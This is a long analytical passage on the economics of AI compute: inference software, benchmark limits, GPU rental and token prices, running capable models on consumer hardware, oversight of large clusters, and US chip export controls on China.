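When a new model comes out, old chips may lack code tuned to run it. This is partly why Kimi K3 runs poorly on the Hopper generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. Part of the apparent advantage of newer chips therefore comes from the work engineers have done to tune code for them.

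Software can change which maker's chips perform better. With the open-source program SGLang, Nvidia's chips ran the GLM 5.3 model for as little as a fifth of AMD's cost per token at 150 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. But SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack at some response speeds when it ran ATOM, AMD's own program. In the MiniMax M3 tests, AMD's chips were slow at moving stored conversations to and from the server's main memory because AMD's software lacked a function for copying many pieces of data at once. Neither a specification sheet nor a test with short, separate requests would reveal this problem.

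Better software lets chips that owners have already bought produce more tokens, which should slow the rate at which those chips lose value. It also makes a few years of falling cost per token a risky basis for a long-term forecast, because software can only bring a chip closer to its limits in memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. Once a chip is near those limits, further gains have to come from better chips or from models that need less work per token.

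### Limits of the tests

The scores come from skilled engineers who tune each entry for weeks or months. Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, notes that an ordinary customer with standard software should not expect the same results. Submitters also help design the tests. For the April round, MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks an Nvidia employee who was a chair of the group that wrote the video-generation test and an AMD employee who worked on another test. Rivals can object to an unfair rule, but buyers have less say in how the tests are designed.

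Companies choose which tests to enter. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in April, and Google did not enter its TPU v7, as taekim reported in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google's and Amazon's chips looked cheapest in the comparison of peak speed per dollar, so the missing results leave a large gap. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and system sizes in April, so their results are only partly comparable.

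The models used in the tests also become outdated. Llama 2 70B came out in 2023 and was still in use as a test in September 2026, by which time much of the demand came from agents with far longer conversations. MLCommons (2026) created Endpoints partly because test rounds every six months could not keep up with new models. Its agent tests include more than 900 recorded sessions with over 30,000 requests, according to Workato, a software company that supplied some of them. Frequent changes keep a test relevant but make it harder to track progress over many years, which the TOP500 does best.

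Few outsiders can repeat the largest runs. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result in November used 10,240 GB300s. At $2 per chip, renting them for an hour would cost about $20,000, and the test takes only a few minutes. It is harder to find that many of the newest chips in one network and an owner willing to interrupt other work. Microsoft matched the scale with the older GB200, but it is one of Nvidia's largest customers. Universities and independent testers can check a single server or rack, but for larger clusters they mostly have to rely on the companies that build them or rent them out.

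## Prices for renting chips and using models

Most people who use AI never buy an AI chip. A small company may rent one by the hour, a programmer pays for tokens, and a manager using an AI agent cares about the cost of each finished task. Market prices reflect factors such as profit, shortages and idle time, which specifications and benchmarks leave out. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster than the price of computing, and chip rental prices have sometimes risen.

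### From a chip-hour to a finished task

A company that sells access to a model pays for chips by the hour and spreads that cost over the tokens they produce:

price per token = rent per hour ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use × (1 − margin))

The user pays for every token the model writes, including its reasoning and its failed attempts:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

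One example is the server from the previous section, which runs a 70-billion-parameter model for 100 users on eight H100s. The rent is a market price from September 2026, and the last four assumptions are only illustrative.

| What enters | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3.28 per chip-hour | $26.24 per hour |
| Speed at full load | 15,800 tokens per second | $0.46 per million tokens |
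| Idle capacity | 40% in use | $1.15 per million tokens |
| Margin | Seller keeps half the price | $2.31 per million tokens |
| Length of reasoning | 20,000 tokens per attempt | 4.6 cents per attempt |
| Failures | Half of attempts succeed | 9.2 cents per finished task |

Better chips mainly affect the first two rows. Cutting the reasoning from 20,000 tokens to 2,000 would save the same amount as a tenfold fall in chip rental prices.

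A model's size affects its speed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, points out that DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. The cost of renting chips falls by less, because they must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

### Chip rents from 2023 to 2026

H100s were scarce in 2023, and smaller cloud companies commonly charged $4 to $8 an hour for one. Supply then caught up with demand, and by 2025 rents of $2 to $3 were typical. Rents rose again in the second half of 2026. The table gives dollars per chip-hour from several sources. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

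| Date in 2026 | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn marketplace | 2.69 | | | |
| September 7 | Ornn marketplace | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | |
| Before October 1 | Nebius list price | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| From October 1 | Nebius list price | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Mid-October | Index of transactions | 2.74 | | | |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | 3.53 | | | |
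| November 28 | Implied market price | | | 9.52 | 10.85 |

The Ornn prices come from 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), which attributes the 22% rise in the H100's rent to a shortage of newer chips. But the rent moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within those 30 days, so comparing two dates could easily mislead. The choice of measure also matters, since the advertised median in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) is 29% above the transaction price for the same month.

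Nebius raised its GPU prices by 17% to 21%, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The B200 figure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) is 41% above Ornn's price from less than twelve weeks earlier, but the two may not be fully comparable. The Nebius increases are stronger evidence because they are changes in one seller's prices for the same chips.

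Rents can rise while price-performance improves because rent depends on current demand for existing chips, whereas price-performance compares the purchase prices of successive chips, which change slowly. In Epoch AI's figures, the computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic grow faster than the capacity sold each quarter. New accelerators are also hard to make quickly, partly because memory is scarce.

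A shortage of new chips also raises the rent of old ones. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so when a B200 rents for $6.75 an hour, a customer who could get either chip would pay up to about $2.93 for an H100. H100s actually rented for $3.28, which suggests that some customers couldn't get B200s or had reasons to stay with the older chip. At the late November price of $9.52, a B200 cost more than $4 per H100-equivalent hour, so a customer renting one got less peak computing per dollar than someone who had rented an H100 in August.

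These rents are well above the cost of supplying the chips. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. With the same ratio of computing to power as Stargate Abilene, it would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the owner writes off the whole site over four years and rents out every chip all the time, the cost is about $0.96 per H100-equivalent hour, or $2.20 per B300 hour. The November price was almost five times that. Including interest and idle time would narrow the gap, and customers with long contracts probably pay less than the market price, but scarcity must account for much of the difference.

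High rents also keep old chips valuable. At $3.28 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $28,700 a year, more than its typical 2025 purchase price. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies inflate their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly. The 2026 rents are evidence against his view, but rents could fall quickly if supply caught up, as they did after 2023.

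### The average price of a token

Sellers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that a given model's price fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers gained because new models were better than old ones at similar prices.

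To measure that gain, Zhu estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and used a regression to track prices. At constant ability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The result depends on how well the benchmarks measure ability. Zhu found signs that six of the main benchmarks were in some models' training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall to about 30% a year. The estimate also uses list prices and counts every listing equally. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year when models were weighted equally and about 21-fold when they were weighted by use. The sample is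 small and the intervals are wide, but customers seem to have moved toward the models that offered the largest savings.

### The price of a benchmark score

The price of the cheapest model that can do a given job has fallen much faster than the market average. In *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running three tests on different models: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI and the lowest available token prices from archived pages of the tracking firm Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

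The team then fitted this equation for each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), which gives more weight to each point gained near 0% or 100%. A negative β₂ means the price of achieving a given score falls every year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

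| Test | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

The paper summarizes this as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. The software result rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

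Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of falling prices by comparing open-weight and closed models. Any cloud company can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. They attributed any extra fall in the price of closed models to shrinking profit margins. They then removed hardware improvements from the open-weight trend and attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

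The estimate for competition is weak. Prices for the two groups fell at nearly the same rate on GPQA, but the rates differed by a factor of 2.5 on AIME, and their intervals overlap on both tests. Cloud companies may also have cut their margins on open models. The method would count those cuts as better algorithms, along with fuller servers and faster inference software, because "algorithms" here includes nearly everything except chip price.

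Gundlach and colleagues also make a small error in the hardware step. They treat Rahman's 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is equivalent to a 43% gain. This has little effect on the result. For open models on GPQA, the remaining factor is 3.2 by their method, 3.5 with Rahman's 30% gain and 3.1 with a 49% gain.

### Why Epoch AI finds a faster fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

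That example is far from typical. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Prices also fall faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for puzzles based on games (7- to 10-fold).

Several differences help explain why this estimate is higher than that of Gundlach and colleagues. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five tests and data going back to 2023, so its mix of subjects and dates is different. Zhu notes that the method also compares reasoning settings and token budgets, which probably matters a good deal. A new model may write more tokens than an old one on its highest setting but can match the old score with far fewer on a low setting, so a search for the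 cheapest method finds the low setting. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since 13-fold is well within the AIME interval and only just outside the GPQA interval.

None of these studies shows that real work has become cheaper at the same rate. Developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task. But Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, each the cheapest at its level, which was too few to test that estimate. Investors may also be paying for part of the decline if companies sell tokens below cost.

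### Hardware's share of the fall

If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year and the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year, hardware accounts for ln(1.49) ÷ ln(13), or about 16%, of the price decline on a logarithmic scale. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall in price | Hardware's share at 49% a year | Hardware's share at 30% a year |
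|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (cheapest way to reach a score) | 16% | 10% |
| 10-fold | 17% | 11% |
| 5-fold | 25% | 16% |
| 1.7-fold (average price of a token at constant ability) | 78% | 51% |

Hardware accounts for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fall in the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, and it could account for most of the fall in the market average price.

These shares are rough because the series measure different things over different periods. The 49% is a gain in peak speed per dollar of purchase price, but companies that sell tokens often rent their chips and depend heavily on memory bandwidth, which has improved much more slowly per dollar. On the other hand, linked racks and 4-bit arithmetic can improve inference by more than the gain in peak speed. Some gains also have more than one cause. A smaller model may match an older one only because its developer could afford more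 computing to train it, but the calculation attributes the whole gain to algorithms.

In the autumn of 2026, Nebius customers paid about a fifth more to rent the same chip. This put upward pressure on their token prices, so any fall in those prices had to come from software, smaller models or thinner margins.

### Why total spending rises

The price of a given level of ability falls, but many users switch to better models and give them longer jobs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger, and they reason longer before answering. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much.

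Running SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars for a single model, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the test constant, about half of the measured progress on GPQA disappears, compared with 12% to 14% for mathematics and software.

Demand also grows because cheaper AI is worth using for more things. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calls this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents is rising fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and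 by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, roughly 90 times as much, though both figures include training as well as inference.

### Ord's worry and Epoch AI's reply

If the best results cost more each year, impressive demonstrations may be a poor guide to what businesses can afford. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from METR, which tests AI agents. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would take, giving an hourly cost to compare with a wage.

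At the task length where each model was cheapest, o3 cost $40 per hour of human work, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

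Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and concludes that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because it comes from one chart with a handful of models, Ord did not plot cost against release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that Ord suspects were several times too high. The steep rise in cost near each model's limit is better supported, because it appears in every AI model's curve on the chart.

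Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new abilities can be expensive at first but do not stay so. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

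In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Ord used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model to calculate that developers would need 10,000 times as much of this training to match the benefit of 100 times as much computing at inference. If so, further progress would depend on users paying for longer reasoning. In the same reply, Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since.

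The two positions are compatible because Ord considers what the newest ability costs when it first appears, and Epoch AI considers what the same ability costs later. Suppose an agent can do a job but costs ten times too much. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, it will become affordable in 12 to 17 months. With better chips alone, that would take nearly six years. Epoch AI warns that the price decline could slow, since a model may need some minimum size to be a capable agent, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

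Lower prices help less with long tasks on which agents often fail. *Agent economics*, a simple model built on Ord's earlier work, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. The expected cost per success is then proportional to *L* × 2^(*L*/*h*), where *L* is the task's length and *h* is the half-life, while a person's cost is proportional to *L* alone. A tenfold price cut therefore extends the longest task worth giving to the agent by 3.3 half-lives, which is between six and seven hours for an agent with a two-hour half-life. The formula pessimistically assumes that the agent starts over after each failure, but it leaves out the cost of checking which attempt succeeded.

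## Which capable models run on small machines

Lower token prices help people who buy AI from a company that runs it. Someone who can run a capable model on their own machine does not need such a company, and nobody can cut off their access. How soon that becomes possible depends on the cost of training a model and on the hardware needed to run it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

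*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines price-performance and algorithmic efficiency into one measure of how good a model a developer gets for a given amount spent on training. When this measure improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Each developer can also reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

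Suppose that each year a dollar buys four times as much training as the year before, and that a certain ability costs $100 million to train today. A large developer spends $100 million on each model and a small one spends $1 million. The last two columns show what each developer's model would cost to train at today's prices.

| Years from now | Cost of today's ability | Small budget buys | Large budget buys |
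|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $4 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| 3.3 | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |

The small developer reaches today's ability after 3.3 years (ln(100) ÷ ln(4)). By then the large developer is training models that would cost $10 billion today. The lag stays at 3.3 years if both budgets stay the same, but it grows if the large developer raises its spending 2.4-fold a year, as frontier developers have done since 2016. In that case, if the large developer first reaches an ability two years from now, the small developer would reach it 4.6 years later.

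Leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them by almost nothing. But a small advantage can be worth a lot in trading or law, where the result depends on beating an opponent. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for example by building AI into products that people already use.

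The table assumes that all developers train their own models. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that if a company publishes its model's parameters, other people need only enough hardware to run the model, not train it. The lag can then be much shorter than 3.3 years.

### The lag on a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on one gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. The lag varied between four measures:

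| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including the next two | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

Epoch AI included models of up to 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, was the top card, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then fitted one trend line to the best scores of these models and another to the best scores overall, and averaged the distance between the lines. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

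The lag was longest where people judged the answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag in test scores.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its research up to November 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but other scores allow a rough update. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 when GPT-5 was set to low reasoning. Gemma 4 came out eight months after GPT-5, but the true lag behind the frontier was probably longer, because GPT-5 does better with more reasoning.

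In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B under Apache 2.0, a license that allows commercial use (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0*, 2026). It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026). In June, yaroslavvb had calculated that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier (*How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out in March, so Qwen3.8 27B was five or six months behind the frontier on this index.

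That is close to the lag for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that lag at four months on its index of many benchmarks, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. By these measures, being limited to a single gaming card adds little delay.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model in GLM-5.2's class would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index in August 2026, so either the forecast was much too cautious or the index overstates the smaller model's ability. There is some evidence for the second explanation.

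### What makes a model fit

A model runs well only if the machine's fast memory can hold all of this:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory for the conversation + software overhead

Epoch AI assumes that a model stored at 4-bit precision takes up 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than half a byte because the file also contains some higher-precision numbers. It allows about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 for software. With 14.6 gigabytes for its parameters, Qwen3.8 27B then needs about 24 gigabytes in total and fits on an RTX 5090. At 16 bits, the parameters alone would take up 54 gigabytes. Long reasoning also uses memory, so when the conversation grows from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, the largest model that fits on the card drops from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

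Lower precision reduces quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the loss at one to three index points for an ordinary 4-bit model. Some users go below 4 bits. A programmer known as antirez published a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its 284 billion parameters in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive ones in 8. It averages 2.3 bits per parameter and takes up 81 gigabytes.

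Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves time but not memory. On a laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip and plenty of memory, a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters generates 8 to 12 tokens a second, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which uses 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, generates 40 to 60.

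Distillation improves a small model without enlarging it. A large model answers many questions, and the developer trains the small model to imitate its answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, and 62% after DeepSeek trained it further on the output of its much larger R1 model. Someone must first pay to train the large model.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows how much these methods achieved together. In May 2024 the best open-weight model that ran on Apple's top laptop scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two years later the best one scored 47. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes over that period, and memory bandwidth rose by only half. The comparison is good evidence that better models, rather than better chips, accounted for nearly all the gain on this kind of machine. The article also describes the gain as intelligence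 doubling every 10.7 months, but that figure means little because the index has no natural zero.

### From a phone to a small server

The next table applies the memory formula to open-weight models from 2026. It counts only the memory for the parameters, at 4 bits each except for the 2.3-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Machine | Memory (gigabytes) | Model | Parameters (billions) | Size (gigabytes) |
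|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 | Gemma 4 E2B | about 2 in active use | 1.1 |
| Mid-range laptop | 32 | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 14 |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 15 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 81 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 | GLM-5.2 | 753 | 407 |
| Three such servers | 1,920 | Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 1,512 |

A model on a phone shares memory with the operating system and other apps, so it has much less than 8 gigabytes available. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, reports that Gemma 4 E2B needs about 1.5 gigabytes in total and generates more than 60 tokens a second on small devices. The next larger model, E4B, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval 23 months after GPT-4o came out, according to Tunguz, an investor. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, so this result does not show that E4B equals GPT-4o in general. Still, models that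 run on phones appear to be about two years behind the frontier, compared with six months to a year for models that run on a gaming card.

Memory bandwidth limits speed on the laptops. The M5 Max reads 614 gigabytes a second, which caps the output of Qwen3.8 27B at 42 tokens a second.

Eight bare H100 chips would cost about $208,000, but at September 2026 prices anyone could rent them for about $26 an hour. Slower machines can also hold very large models. Willison cites the developer Awni Hannun, who in November 2025 ran the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they generated about 15 tokens a second.

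### Where small models fall short

Small models can store fewer facts. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 the same overall index score, but on a test of factual knowledge that also penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A much larger model from the same family as Qwen3.5 27B scored −30. More reasoning does not close this gap, but a search tool might help when the missing facts are online.

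Closed models also have a larger lead than public benchmarks show. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practice on, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. But they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Those two models need a server, so this is better evidence of what small companies can run than of what people can run on one graphics card.

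Small models can do well at agent tasks. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting 55 to 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of such tasks. But long tasks take a lot of computing. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that on a test of office work, Alibaba's largest model took 64 steps per task and read 15 times as many tokens as the previous version, which took 14 steps.

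The small version is slow too. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average of 29 minutes per task on a hosted service that writes 64 tokens a second. A laptop limited to 42 tokens a second would probably need at least 45 minutes. It would also take longer to read the input, which is 77 tokens for every token the model writes. Under Epoch AI's memory assumptions, a session of 100,000 tokens would need more than 80 gigabytes of working memory, far more than a gaming card has. Newer models store conversations more compactly, but long sessions still work better on larger machines.

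Hardware progress will not remove these limits quickly if memory per dollar keeps growing at only about 9% a year, as it has on Nvidia's data center GPUs. Phone and laptop makers also compete with AI data centers for memory. In a shortage, they may have to raise prices or install less memory in their devices, which would delay the spread of local models even as the models improve.

The claim that frontier abilities soon reach everyone is about half right. Someone with a $2,500 card can run a model that matches last year's frontier performance on many tests but lacks the frontier's factual knowledge. They can also run perhaps one slow agent, while a company can run thousands. Owners of ordinary phones and laptops wait longer. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* extends the trend for models that fit on an average laptop to predict when they will match Anthropic's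 strongest models of 2026. The date in its title implies a wait of about three years.

### Controlling access to large machines

Some proposed safeguards rely on there being only a few very large AI clusters. Governments could monitor the companies that use them, require safety tests before release, and ask cloud providers to check who their customers are. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that such oversight can address the most severe risks for a time, because the largest developers usually reach dangerous abilities first. The oversight also limits how many copies of a model anyone can run.

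The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones may be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyberattack and defense tasks, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Epoch also used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the source code before users receive the update. For six releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

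Once a developer has published a model's parameters, controlling large machines does little to stop small-scale misuse. A cloud company can question a customer who rents eight H100s, but it cannot see what someone runs on a gaming card. The developer cannot recall the copies either. For dangerous abilities, the decision to publish therefore matters more than the price of hardware, and any testing has to happen before publication.

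Rules based on training compute can also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. A rule that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but missed Kimi K2.5. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses more models each year. A threshold that rises with the frontier also leaves out models that were recently at the frontier.

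Oversight of large clusters still has some effect on small machines, because small models get much of their ability from larger ones. Slowing or securing the largest training runs would delay when people can run more capable models at home. The delay would be shorter if other developers could distill a closed model by collecting its answers, as US agencies accuse several Chinese firms of doing.

Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using the months before an ability spreads to prepare for it. Developers could share what they find with governments and use their stronger models to repair software before attackers can exploit it with weaker ones. In the Firefox case, delivering updates sooner would leave attackers less time. Defense may not work as well in biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design. For such threats, Pilz, Heim and Brown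 suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

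## What restricted chip supply in China shows

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers kept their engineers and their access to published research, so the controls are a natural experiment, an event that changes one factor for one group without a researcher arranging it. In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed American models by roughly four to eight months on broad measures of ability, not the years that would be expected if chips were all that mattered. The experiment is messy, though, because the rules kept changing and Chinese companies still got access to a lot of restricted computing.

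### The rules and the chips made to fit them

The controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by how many bits each number has. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the H800. The A800 was a similar version of the older A100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists sales of chips just under the thresholds as one of the gaps in the first rule.

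A year later the government dropped the link-speed test. According to Rhodium Group, the new limits were a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip with a performance density (TPP per square millimeter of silicon) of at least 5.92. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

| Date | Change | Effect on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on TPP and link speed together | A100 and H100 blocked, A800 and H800 allowed |
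| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and performance density | A800 and H800 blocked, H20 allowed |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese chips harder to make |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Sales halted for three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 | H200 and AMD's MI325X possible |
| November 2026 | License required for large-scale remote access | Renting chips abroad harder |

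The January 2026 limit is more than four times the 2023 one. Chips must also have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

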